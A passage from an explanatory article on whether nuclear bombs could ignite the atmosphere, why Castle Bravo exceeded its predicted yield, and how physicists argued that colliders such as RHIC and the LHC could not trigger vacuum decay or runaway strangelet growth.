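The authors left out several other effects because they could not calculate them with confidence. These effects would have left even less of the bomb's energy to heat the air, so omitting them made the danger look greater.

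### Light that takes energy from electrons

Bremsstrahlung escapes easily from a small ball of hot air, but in a larger ball much of the light hits an electron on the way out. This collision is called Compton scattering. An electron at rest gains energy from the collision, while a very hot electron usually loses energy to the light.

Light of moderate energy travels about 40 metres through ordinary air before it scatters from an electron. Any region big enough to keep its alpha particles from escaping is also big enough for much of its light to scatter. Each scattering takes more energy from the electrons, which then take more from the nuclei, and the burning weakens. The 1946 paper estimates that this loss could exceed the loss from bremsstrahlung at some temperatures. The same process had spoiled Teller's early plans for burning deuterium.

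The authors considered what would happen if the air somehow began to burn. The burning region would spread outwards as a shell, and any part of the shell would eventually look nearly flat, so they treated it as a flat wave. Light would scatter repeatedly inside the wave before escaping, and they found that the resulting Compton losses should put out the burning within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

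A small fire in the air would therefore lose its fast particles, and a large one would lose more and more energy to light. There may be a range of sizes in between where neither effect is strong and safety depends on the bremsstrahlung margin of 1.6.

Wiescher and Langanke quote the 1946 report's statement that 10 MeV would be impossible to reach without bombs "which greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". They take it to mean that more powerful bombs would still pose a danger. That reading is hard to accept because the report's next sentence states that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction impossible even with bombs of the required size. However, the report's estimate of the Compton losses was rougher than the rest of the work, and the report acknowledges that some of the numbers in that estimate might be wrong.

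### The authors' reservations

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought temperatures near 10 MeV were hardly possible, but they still wanted better measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. At those temperatures, the electrical repulsion between nuclei does little to prevent fusion, so the safety of the air depends directly on the fusion cross section.

Their argument about Compton losses assumed that the burning took the form of a simple flat wave, but they left open "the distant possibility" that "some other less simple mode of burning" could keep going.

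It is hard to see what that mode would be. The comparison between fusion and bremsstrahlung does not depend on the shape of the burning region, so a more complicated shape alone would not change the result. The particles would have to behave differently from those in an ordinary hot gas, for example by causing new reactions before they slowed down. The 1946 report considers this only briefly, in its discussion of secondary reactions. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood examined such chains of reactions again in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* and also concluded that the atmosphere could not burn.

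The 1946 report also warned that even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination might still be a worldwide catastrophe. This is easy to believe, because fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres of a bomb would release as much energy as 1.5 million megatons of TNT, about 75 million times the energy of the Trinity test. The main argument against this scenario is the heating calculation, since a bomb that cannot heat the first sphere of air enough cannot start even a fire that later dies out.

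"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread through the air, and that unlimited spread is even less likely. The next sentence calls for further work. The abstract is less cautious and describes a chain reaction in air as impossible.

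## Has the 1946 conclusion held up?

Physicists have rechecked the 1946 calculation several times and have always reached the same conclusion. They have also measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to assume. The nuclei fuse less readily than the three assumed, so the real margin of safety is larger than the one in the 1946 report.

### Checks for the hydrogen bomb

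Teller himself requested the first recheck in 1951, while the United States was preparing its first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. He asked the nuclear theorist Gregory Breit to redo the atmospheric calculation from first principles, using what physicists had learned since 1946. Breit's group found some better ways to approach the problem but reached essentially the same answer. The historian Alex Wellerstein recounts this in a comment printed with *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). He doubts that Teller expected any danger, but thinks the request shows that Teller considered the question worth checking again.

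The 1946 paper also called for a better experimental value for the nitrogen cross section. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, took on the measurement. To fire nitrogen nuclei at each other hard enough to fuse, he first needed nitrogen atoms with three electrons removed, because accelerators only work on charged particles. He had a working source by November 1950. The next year he began building a 63-inch cyclotron, a circular accelerator, inside one of the magnets that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It began operating in 1952, the year of the hydrogen bomb test. According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that housed the machine, Zucker and Harry Reynolds found the cross section too small to make atmospheric ignition a credible threat.

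Accounts of the result differ slightly. Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate of the fusion rate, while Wiescher and Langanke write that Zucker and others found fusion less likely than the geometric cross section implied. Both accounts can be right if the estimate is read as an upper limit, which is how the 1946 report used it.

By 1974 physicists had also measured nitrogen fusion at energies near the Coulomb barrier. They found that below the barrier the cross section falls as Gamow's theory of tunnelling predicts, according to *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). These measurements confirmed the part of the 1946 calculation that matters most at the temperatures real bombs produce.

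### The scare of 1975

Horace Dudley, who repeated the three-in-a-million figure, revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975. He described an accidental chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and melt the planet to its core. Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, declined to discuss Dudley's eccentric ideas about "aether energy" and varying radioactive half-lives.

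According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe agreed with Dudley in his 1976 reply that there must never be a nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) summarises his physical argument that fusion sustains itself only under great pressure.

Pressure matters in bombs and stars, where it holds the fuel together long enough to burn, but compressing air would barely change the balance between fusion and bremsstrahlung.

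Bethe had been more patient with the worry thirty years earlier, when he wrote in the same magazine that public concern about chain reactions in air and water was "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946). Wellerstein suspects that the exchange with Dudley left Bethe sick of the subject, and that he later played down how much effort it had taken to settle the question.

A more serious challenge came from the physicist J. R. McNally, who had privately proposed a chain of secondary reactions in 1974, which fast fragments cause before they slow down. For example, an alpha particle hits nitrogen and produces oxygen-17, then another alpha particle hits the oxygen-17 and releases a neutron. This was close to the "less simple mode of burning" that the 1946 report could not rule out.

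Batzel replied to McNally that experimenters had found no cross section above a quarter of a barn for either reaction, less than a tenth of what a chain reaction would need. The fast particles also slow down quickly, and other reactions absorb them.

### The Livermore calculations

The government agency responsible for nuclear weapons asked Livermore to look at the problem again, and the laboratory used its weapons codes to simulate explosions in air and deep water. Batzel reported the results in December 1975.

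For the air, the Livermore physicists assumed an explosion of 375 megatons (million tons of TNT), released in a small fraction of a microsecond. They set the nitrogen cross section at five times the geometric value above the barrier and kept it at 1 barn below, even at energies where nitrogen practically never fuses. For all the other reactions, they used cross sections ten to a thousand times the measured ones. Fusion in the air still stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the explosion's energy.

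The fivefold cross section makes this a demanding test. The lowest safety factor in the 1946 report was 1.6, at 10 MeV, so a cross section five times as large would have made fusion outpace bremsstrahlung at that temperature. The simulated burning still died out, because the air around the explosion radiated away its heat too quickly. The result therefore supports the 1946 argument that a bomb could not heat enough air, without relying on the thin margin at 10 MeV.

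The sea needed a separate calculation because water is about a thousand times denser than air and contains some deuterium. Livermore modelled the release of 500 megatons in water with more than a hundred times the natural amount of deuterium. Fusion added 0.006 per cent, or about 30,000 tons of TNT. Two deuterium nuclei have to meet before they can fuse, so the energy released by fusion falls roughly as the square of their concentration. In real seawater, fusion would have added some 20,000 times less energy, or about a ton and a half of TNT. Even pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen, did not sustain fusion.

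Each simulation covers only one explosion. Weaver and Wood, also at Livermore, looked for conditions that any burning wave must meet to travel indefinitely through a flat layer of air or water. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, they distinguished waves in which matter and radiation are at similar temperatures from waves in which the matter is much hotter.

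Batzel's letter, which cites their work as in preparation, shows why air fails in both cases:

- If matter and radiation reach similar temperatures, the radiation takes almost all the energy, as in the 1946 argument, and the air stays below about 17 million kelvin even if all its nitrogen burns.
- If the matter is much hotter than the radiation, its electrons lose energy through bremsstrahlung and by scattering light. At any plausible temperature, fusion could not make up these losses even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the most reactive fusion fuel known. (Tritium is a form of hydrogen with two neutrons.)

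Even with secondary reactions included, Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a detonation "under any circumstances".

According to Wellerstein, the Livermore scientists found that the ocean could burn only if it held twenty times as much deuterium as it does and a bomb of 200 million megatons set it off. The largest bomb ever exploded released 50 megatons.

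### What the bomb tests prove

The Soviet Union tested that 50-megaton bomb, known as the Tsar Bomba, over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 1961. According to Wiescher and Langanke, it became experimentally clear afterwards that the conditions for igniting the air or sea had not been reached.

This is true, but it is little evidence of how large the safety margin was. Air that came within a factor of two of igniting would look the same after a test as air that came nowhere near. No test could have justified its own risk, since its result came only after the risk had been taken.

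The size of the Tsar Bomba does show which parts of the 1946 argument still matter. By that report's figures, heating the 57-metre sphere of air to 10 MeV would take about 30,000 megatons, 600 times what the Tsar Bomba released, even if all the energy went into the nuclei. But the 7-metre sphere, which might be enough if nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen, would take somewhat less than 60 megatons on the same assumption. By 1961, physicists could no longer dismiss that case just because bombs were too small.

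They could still dismiss it, because the energy balance rules out burning even at 10 MeV and no bomb puts all its energy into the nuclei of such a small volume of air. Wiescher and Langanke note that the few nuclei that fuse in the air around a real bomb meet with energies of only a few hundred thousand electron-volts.

The tests also caused a nuclear reaction in the air that the 1946 report, which dealt only with ignition, did not cover. Neutrons from the bombs struck nitrogen and turned it into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction can't spread, because it uses up a neutron and releases none. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that by the 1960s it had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 throughout the atmosphere.

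### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, misjudged the yield of this bomb. Its designers expected 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

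The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked the lithium-7 in the fuel. The bomb burned a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When neutrons hit the lithium they make tritium, which fuses readily with the deuterium. Lithium has two stable isotopes, and they make tritium in different ways:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

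Lithium-6 reacts strongly with slow neutrons, so the designers wanted it for the fuel, but it makes up less than 8 per cent of natural lithium and is expensive to separate. Lithium-7 needs neutrons above about 3 MeV to make tritium, and fusing deuterium with tritium releases neutrons of 14 MeV. At that energy, lithium-7 produces about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6. The reaction also releases a neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. If the designers treated lithium-7 as almost inert, they would have underestimated the supply of fuel.

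Physicists knew little about this reaction at the time. One of the first papers to measure it appeared on the day of the test and estimated a cross-section of 0.05 barns for one way of making tritium from lithium-7. By July, Los Alamos had raised its figure for tritium production to about 0.33 barns, close to the modern value of 0.30. The new figure seemed to explain the extra yield, and this explanation spread through popular histories and the laboratory's own documents.

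Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), now say the story is false. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, they report that modern calculations show only a small contribution from lithium-7. They asked colleagues at Livermore for an independent check, and the results were similar. They suspect that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme pressure and heat, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood. They publish no figures from either calculation, so outsiders can't check them. Even so, agreement between two weapons laboratories is better evidence than the timing of a new measurement, on which the earlier explanation largely rested.

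Predicting Bravo's yield was a different kind of problem from ruling out ignition. To show that air could not burn, the physicists needed only an upper limit on the cross section. They assumed 2 barns, and their conclusion holds whether the true value is 1 barn or a thousandth of a barn. Bravo's designers needed the actual values of many quantities, and an error in either direction could make their prediction wrong.

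They could also have calculated an upper limit for the yield by adding up the energy the bomb would release if all its nuclear material reacted. The limit would have been very high, but it would have held however the materials behaved under pressure. It would also have been more useful than a best estimate for deciding how far away people needed to be.

An upper limit can still be too low if the analyst leaves something out. Someone who believed lithium-7 was inert would have omitted the energy from its tritium, and exaggerating the lithium-6 reactions would not reliably have made up for it. The 1946 paper was less open to that mistake with nitrogen, because it counted every collision between two nuclei as the most energetic break-up, whichever reaction would actually have occurred. The risk was greater with secondary reactions, where McNally later found a chain that the paper had not worked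 through.

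## Can the survival of the universe show that colliders will not trigger vacuum decay?

Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different phases, as water can be liquid or ice. The phase that fills our universe may not be the one with the lowest energy. If so, it is metastable, like very pure water cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until something starts a crystal.

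Vacuum decay would start with a small bubble of the lower-energy phase. Forming the bubble's wall costs energy in proportion to its area, while converting the space inside releases energy in proportion to its volume. If σ is the energy of each unit of wall and ε is the energy that each unit of volume releases, a bubble of radius R at rest has the energy

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

A small bubble has a lot of wall for its volume, so it shrinks and disappears. Above a radius of 2σ/ε, growing releases more energy than the added wall requires, and the bubble expands at close to the speed of light. Tunnelling could produce a bubble of that size spontaneously, and the worry about colliders is that a violent collision might produce one sooner.

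In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues had no reliable numbers to put into such a formula. The result depends on how particles behave at very high energies, and especially on the mechanism that gives them mass, which nobody had yet observed. They thought that triggering decay would take a far higher energy density than RHIC could produce, but they could not turn this into a firm limit.

### Hut and Rees's argument

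In their 1983 paper *How Stable Is Our Vacuum?*, Piet Hut and Martin Rees had found a way around the problem. Our past light cone is the region of space and time from which light could have reached us. If a bubble of new vacuum had formed anywhere in it long enough ago, the bubble would already have destroyed us. Hut and Rees therefore estimated how many violent collisions between cosmic rays had taken place in that region.

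For protons, they concluded that even collisions of 10⁸ TeV in the centre of mass had happened often enough to count as safe. That is about seven million times the energy of a collision at the LHC. RHIC collides heavy nuclei, which are rarer in cosmic rays, but Hut and Rees still found about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions. RHIC's experimenters planned about 2 × 10¹¹ over the machine's lifetime. Jaffe and colleagues divided one number by the other:

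2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

They gave this as an upper limit on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

The division works if every collision, natural or artificial, has the same small chance q of starting a bubble. The chance that none of N natural collisions starts one is then about e^(−qN). If q were 1/N, we would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving this long, and if it were 3/N, only 5 per cent. Our survival therefore makes it unlikely that q is much greater than 1/N. Requiring 95 per cent confidence would triple the limit to 6 × 10⁻³⁶, which makes no practical difference.

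The figure of 10⁴⁷, however, is for collisions between iron nuclei, and RHIC collides gold. Nuclei about as heavy as gold are some 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a comparable collision needs two of them, so the number of collisions falls by a factor of 10¹⁰. Jaffe and colleagues gave a limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for gold, but they seem to have left out their formula's correction for the mass of the nuclei at this step. With the correction, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵.

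They also had to extrapolate, because they knew of no direct measurements of such heavy nuclei in cosmic rays above 10 GeV per proton or neutron, a tenth of the energy they needed. But the extrapolation would have to be wrong by a factor of many billions to make the limit worrying.

The speed of the collision products weakens the cosmic-ray argument for strangelets and black holes. It matters much less for vacuum decay, because a bubble above the critical size would expand at nearly the speed of light whatever its initial speed.

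### The same argument for the LHC

Ellis and colleagues got their figure of more than 3 × 10²² LHC-strength impacts on the Earth by multiplying the rate of impacts by the planet's area and age. Each square centimetre of the surface receives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such cosmic rays per second, the surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and the Earth is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

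That is more than 100,000 times the 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions planned for the LHC's two main detectors over a complete programme.

On its own, this would be a weak assurance. If 100,000 programmes have passed without disaster, we can conclude only that the next has at most about a one in 100,000 chance of disaster. That is a high risk to accept when the whole planet is at stake.

For vacuum decay, though, we can count collisions far beyond the Earth. The Sun has about 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has had as many collisions as about a billion LHC programmes would produce. Our galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, and the visible universe has about 10¹¹ similar galaxies. Ellis and colleagues multiplied these numbers to estimate that the universe has had the equivalent of about 10³¹ LHC programmes, with another 3 × 10¹³ every second.

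Strictly, this overstates the evidence about vacuum decay. A bubble that formed last year in a distant galaxy could not have reached us yet, so only collisions inside our past light cone count. Leaving out the others probably lowers the total by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves an enormous margin.

### Could we have seen anything else?

A more serious objection to these calculations is that nobody can observe that the universe around them has been destroyed. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) asked readers to imagine that vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would be gone, but the inhabitants of the few that remained would still look back on billions of years without such a catastrophe, just as we do. Anyone able to ask about the risk would find that they had survived, even if their survival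 had been extremely improbable.

This undermines the inference from e^(−qN) to a limit on q. If observers see a history without disaster whatever the value of q, they can learn little about q from seeing one. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published this objection.

The objection is easier to answer for strangelets and black holes, because we could survive the destruction of other objects and see the results. Tegmark and Bostrom note that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed, and that astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay would leave us no such evidence, because its bubble would travel at nearly the speed of light and we would see it destroy another planet only as it reached us.

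Tegmark and Bostrom instead looked at when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives until then, where τ is the average time before a catastrophe. If τ were a billion years, a region would have an e⁻⁵ chance of lasting 5 billion years and an e⁻⁹·¹ chance of lasting 9.1 billion, so it would be about 60 times as likely to reach the earlier age. We would then be unlikely to find ourselves on a planet that formed as late as ours.

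The later the Earth formed, the longer τ must be. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, 1.6 billion at 99 per cent and 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent. They summarised this as at most one catastrophe per billion years, at 99.9 per cent confidence.

If this is right, the objection makes little difference to the RHIC calculation. Hut and Rees's method in effect assumes that τ is at least about the age of the universe, 13.7 billion years. Replacing this with 1.1 billion years raises the limit on RHIC's risk by a factor of about 12, from 2 × 10⁻³⁶ to roughly 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵.

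Tegmark and Bostrom themselves gave a much higher limit, 10⁻¹² per year, because they wanted one figure for all three collider dangers. They assumed only that natural events would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that even this factor was too high, since the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review made natural disasters only ten times as frequent. He also denied that a risk of 10⁻¹² is "reassuringly small" when the whole Earth is at stake. His objection to the factor of a thousand matters little for vacuum decay, because collisions throughout our past light cone count, which makes the ratio far higher.

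Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, also criticised the use of the Earth's age. If planets face the same yearly risk from the moment they form, early and late planets lose the same share of their potential observers, and the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence about the risk. The date matters only if catastrophes can also stop planets from forming. Kent pointed out that most of the proposed disasters, such as asteroid impacts, would not do this.

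No planet like ours could form in a region where the vacuum had already decayed, so Kent's objection works against a general limit on catastrophes but not against the limit on vacuum decay. That limit still relies on a model of planet formation and on treating humanity as a typical group of observers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn in *Probing the Improbable* that a mistake in either would also make the risk estimate wrong. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) notes that observations at any finite time can never completely rule out a decaying universe, although sufficiently late ones would be strong statistical evidence against it.

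### Is our vacuum metastable?

Physicists know much more about the vacuum than they did in 1999, because experiments at the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012. The boson is a ripple in the Higgs field, which fills all space and gives many particles their mass. The energy of empty space depends on the field's strength, h. When the field is very strong, this energy is roughly λh⁴/4, where λ is a number that changes with energy. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers λ. If λ becomes negative, a strong enough Higgs field has less energy than the vacuum we live in, and our vacuum is metastable.

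With the best measured values, λ becomes negative at around 10¹⁰ GeV, nearly a million times the energy of an LHC collision. If so, the vacuum would not be completely stable, but it should still last far longer than the present age of the universe.

The measured mass of the top quark is only about half of one per cent above the limit for a completely stable vacuum. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts that limit at 171.53 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.42 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured mass as 172.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.7 GeV, and says that stability remains possible.

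The evidence for metastability looks stronger or weaker depending on how physicists determine the mass. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) cites an earlier calculation that the value above would have to be wrong by 1.9 times its uncertainty for the vacuum to be stable. By the same calculation, a more precise value of 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV would have to be wrong by 5.1 times its uncertainty. But physicists get the more precise value by fitting simulated collisions to real ones, and they disagree about exactly how it relates to the mass in the stability calculation. The conclusion that the vacuum is metastable also assumes that no undiscovered particles affect the Higgs field at higher energies.

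Even if the vacuum is metastable, an LHC collision has far too little energy to disturb it in this way. Strumia (*Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, 2023) calculates that the smallest dangerous disturbance of the Higgs field would need about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by a metre. This is more than 200 million times the energy of an LHC collision, and it would have to be concentrated in a region far smaller than a proton.

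Even with enough energy, a collision between two particles is extremely unlikely to create the disturbance, which consists of about 1,000 Higgs bosons overlapping in an orderly way. Strumia puts the chance at around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. In a simplified calculation that probably doesn't apply to the Higgs field, the chance could rise to about e⁻¹⁶⁰. Even so, he estimates that fewer than e¹⁶⁰ cosmic-ray collisions have reached the necessary energy.

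Strumia also found that Hut and Rees probably undercounted the most violent collisions. They assumed that cosmic rays are spread evenly through space, but whatever accelerates cosmic rays may crowd them together. Depending on the source of the cosmic rays, the true number of collisions could be anywhere from a million to 10⁵⁹ times higher. This strengthens the cosmic-ray argument against unknown ways of triggering decay. It is only weak evidence about the stability of the Higgs field, because even that many collisions would probably have left a metastable vacuum intact.

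### Black holes as seeds

A tiny black hole might help vacuum decay start, much as a speck of dust helps water boil. Philipp Burda, Ruth Gregory and Ian Moss proposed this in *Vacuum metastability with black holes* (2015). The rate of decay is proportional to e^(−B), where B measures how hard it is to form a large enough bubble, and they found that a black hole could make B much smaller. The effect is greatest for very light black holes, but these also lose mass fastest through Hawking radiation, so decay has to start before the black hole evaporates.

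*The fate of the Higgs vacuum* (Burda, Gregory and Moss, 2016) extended the calculation to more realistic bubbles and again found rapid decay. According to *Higgs Cosmology and Dark Matter* (2018), decay outpaces evaporation for black holes of 10⁵ to 10⁹ Planck masses, roughly from grams to kilograms. Any black hole left over from the early universe would pass through that range as it evaporated, and a single one could have destroyed everything we see. *The Fate of the Higgs Vacuum* (Gregory and Moss, 2016) concluded that either our universe contains no such black holes or unknown physics stabilises the vacuum.

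Other physicists soon disputed the calculation. *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay* (2022) argues that the rate remains negligible. Much of the disagreement concerns the black hole's surroundings. A bath of radiation as hot as the black hole can help a bubble to form, but a real evaporating black hole radiates into cold space. *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath* (2026) reports that, in simplified models with one dimension of space, the two situations give very different rates, and that decay around the evaporating black hole can stay exponentially rare at any temperature.

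Recent calculations mostly count against the proposal. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds only a weak effect for black holes that form naturally. Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, find that fast-moving bubbles lose energy as radiation soon after they form, so decay is always exponentially suppressed. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026), a calculation in three spatial dimensions, notes that Hawking radiation thins with distance and so becomes less able to create a bubble. It calls the idea that black holes are sufficient to trigger decay "most likely incorrect", including for the Higgs field.

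The proposal would matter for the LHC only if space had extra dimensions that let collisions make black holes. Even its supporters did not think the collider was dangerous. Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?*, found that black holes from a collider could not trigger decay of the Higgs vacuum in the model they studied, though black holes from more energetic cosmic rays might. Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, argued that if such black holes do trigger decay, our survival rules out some theories of extra dimensions. For one extra dimension, it would exclude theories in which gravity becomes strong between about 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸·⁸ eV. Like Hut and Rees, they use survival as evidence, so Tegmark and Bostrom's objection applies to their argument too.

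## How did Brookhaven argue that strangelets were no danger?

Public alarm about RHIC began in the summer of 1999, a few months before its first planned collisions. In the July issue of Scientific American, the physicist Frank Wilczek compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz suspect in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that this comment set off the scare. Wilczek's wording could alarm readers. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, quotes him as calling the production of strangelets at RHIC a "speculative but quite respectable possibility".

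John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked the physicists Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek to gather the arguments about each disaster scenario into one report. They gave strangelets the most space because that fear depends on colliding heavy nuclei, whereas fears of black holes and vacuum decay apply to any collider that reaches a new energy. They accepted that some kinds of strangelet might be dangerous if RHIC could make them.

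### How a strangelet could grow

Quarks obey the exclusion principle, which prevents two identical quarks from occupying the same state. If many up and down quarks are packed together, the low-energy states fill up and the remaining quarks must occupy higher-energy ones. Turning some of them into strange quarks makes new low-energy states available. But strange quarks are heavier, and the extra mass requires energy. Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that the energy saved might exceed the energy required, which would make strange matter more stable than ordinary nuclei.

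Ordinary nuclei could still last for billions of years, because changing one or two of a nucleus's quarks into strange quarks raises its energy. Many quarks would have to change at once, and each change is slow. For iron, Dar and colleagues estimate that about 56 quarks would have to change. A strangelet that already existed would remove this obstacle, because it could absorb ordinary matter and convert the new quarks one at a time.

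A negatively charged strangelet that came to rest in the shielding around the collider would attract a nearby nucleus, which is positively charged, and absorb some of its protons and neutrons. This would release energy and leave the strangelet with a positive charge. If strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, the strangelet would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. A larger strangelet has more quarks that can capture electrons, so Jaffe and colleagues expected it to grow exponentially, at least until the heat drove away the surrounding material.

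Dar and colleagues estimated that once the strangelet reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would be heavy enough to sink through solid rock to the centre of the Earth. At five times that mass it would be larger than an atom, and the sign of its charge would no longer matter. It might eventually convert the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

A small strangelet with a positive charge would repel nuclei and collect a cloud of electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does. One with a charge of 7 would behave chemically like very heavy nitrogen. To grow, it would have to get through the same Coulomb barrier that keeps nitrogen nuclei in the air apart. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that a strangelet with a charge of 6 would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature at a rate of about 10^(−200,000) per second.

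Even a negatively charged strangelet might stop growing if it reached a size at which a positive charge was more stable, or if the energy it released broke it apart. The four reviewers did not rely on these possibilities in their case for safety because they could not model them accurately.

### What would have to be true

For RHIC to start this process, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to live long enough to come to rest. The lumps would also have to be negatively charged, and RHIC's collisions would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues argued that each condition was unlikely to hold.

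Physicists could not reliably calculate whether strange matter is stable in bulk. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the force between quarks, is well established, but they could not solve its equations reliably at the density of strange matter. They instead used simplified models that treat quarks as trapped in a bag. In these models, strange matter is stable only if the energy needed to make the bag is lower than physicists usually assume. The reviewers called stability unlikely but possible, while Dar and colleagues regarded the question as open. Searches had found no evidence that strange matter is stable. Strangelets in ordinary material would look like extremely heavy isotopes of known elements, and nobody had found any. Astronomers had not found a star that had to consist of strange matter either.

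**Survival of small lumps.** Quarks at the surface of a lump are less tightly bound than those inside, and a small lump is mostly surface. Physicists measure a lump's size by its mass number A, which is the number of quarks divided by three, because a proton or neutron contains three quarks. According to Ellis and colleagues, surface effects would add about 50 MeV of energy per unit of A in a strangelet with A = 20, and 85 MeV with A = 10. Ordinary nuclei are bound by only about 7 MeV per proton or neutron, so such small lumps could survive only if strange matter were bound far more tightly than nuclei are. A dangerous strangelet would also need to last about 10⁻⁷ seconds to leave the detector and stop in the shielding. The reviewers estimated that strangelets that can shed protons or neutrons would usually break up faster than that.

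An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks each have −1/3, so equal numbers of all three make neutral matter. Strange quarks are heavier, so there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves a positive charge. However, the forces between quarks in strange matter are mostly repulsive and are weaker for heavy quarks, so very strong forces would favour strange quarks and could make the charge negative. The same repulsion would also tend to push the strangelet apart, which makes a negatively charged strangelet less likely to be stable. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously proved that stable strangelets must be positive.

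The reviewers argued that a RHIC collision would be too hot for a strangelet to survive. Strangelets are cold by nuclear standards, and the energy holding their particles together is at most tens of MeV. The reviewers repeated a comparison between producing a strangelet this way and making an ice cube in a furnace.

A negative strangelet is also harder to make than a positive one because it needs more strange quarks. If it has equal numbers of up and down quarks and a charge Z, then

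number of strange quarks = A − 2Z

A strangelet with A = 20 and a charge of +4 needs 12 strange quarks, and one with a charge of −1 needs 22.

The reviewers estimated how often particles leaving a collision would happen to clump together into such an object. In earlier experiments at the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older Brookhaven accelerator, each additional proton or neutron made a nucleus about 50 times rarer. They assumed a further factor of 5 for every strange quark. Nearly every collision makes a deuterium nucleus, which has A = 2, so reaching A = 20 takes 18 more steps:

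(1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would therefore have a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of making a strangelet. This estimate overstates the danger because it assumes that any suitable clump would rearrange itself into a strangelet. Even if each extra particle made the clump only 5 times rarer, the chance per collision would be about 10⁻²⁸, which is still negligible.

Theory also implied that strangelets would be harder to make at higher energies, so earlier, lower-energy heavy-ion experiments should have been more likely than RHIC to produce them. Dar and colleagues noted that one experiment at CERN had already gathered as many lead collisions as RHIC would make gold collisions in a century. Searches at the AGS had found no strangelets and put their rate below about one in 10⁹ collisions.

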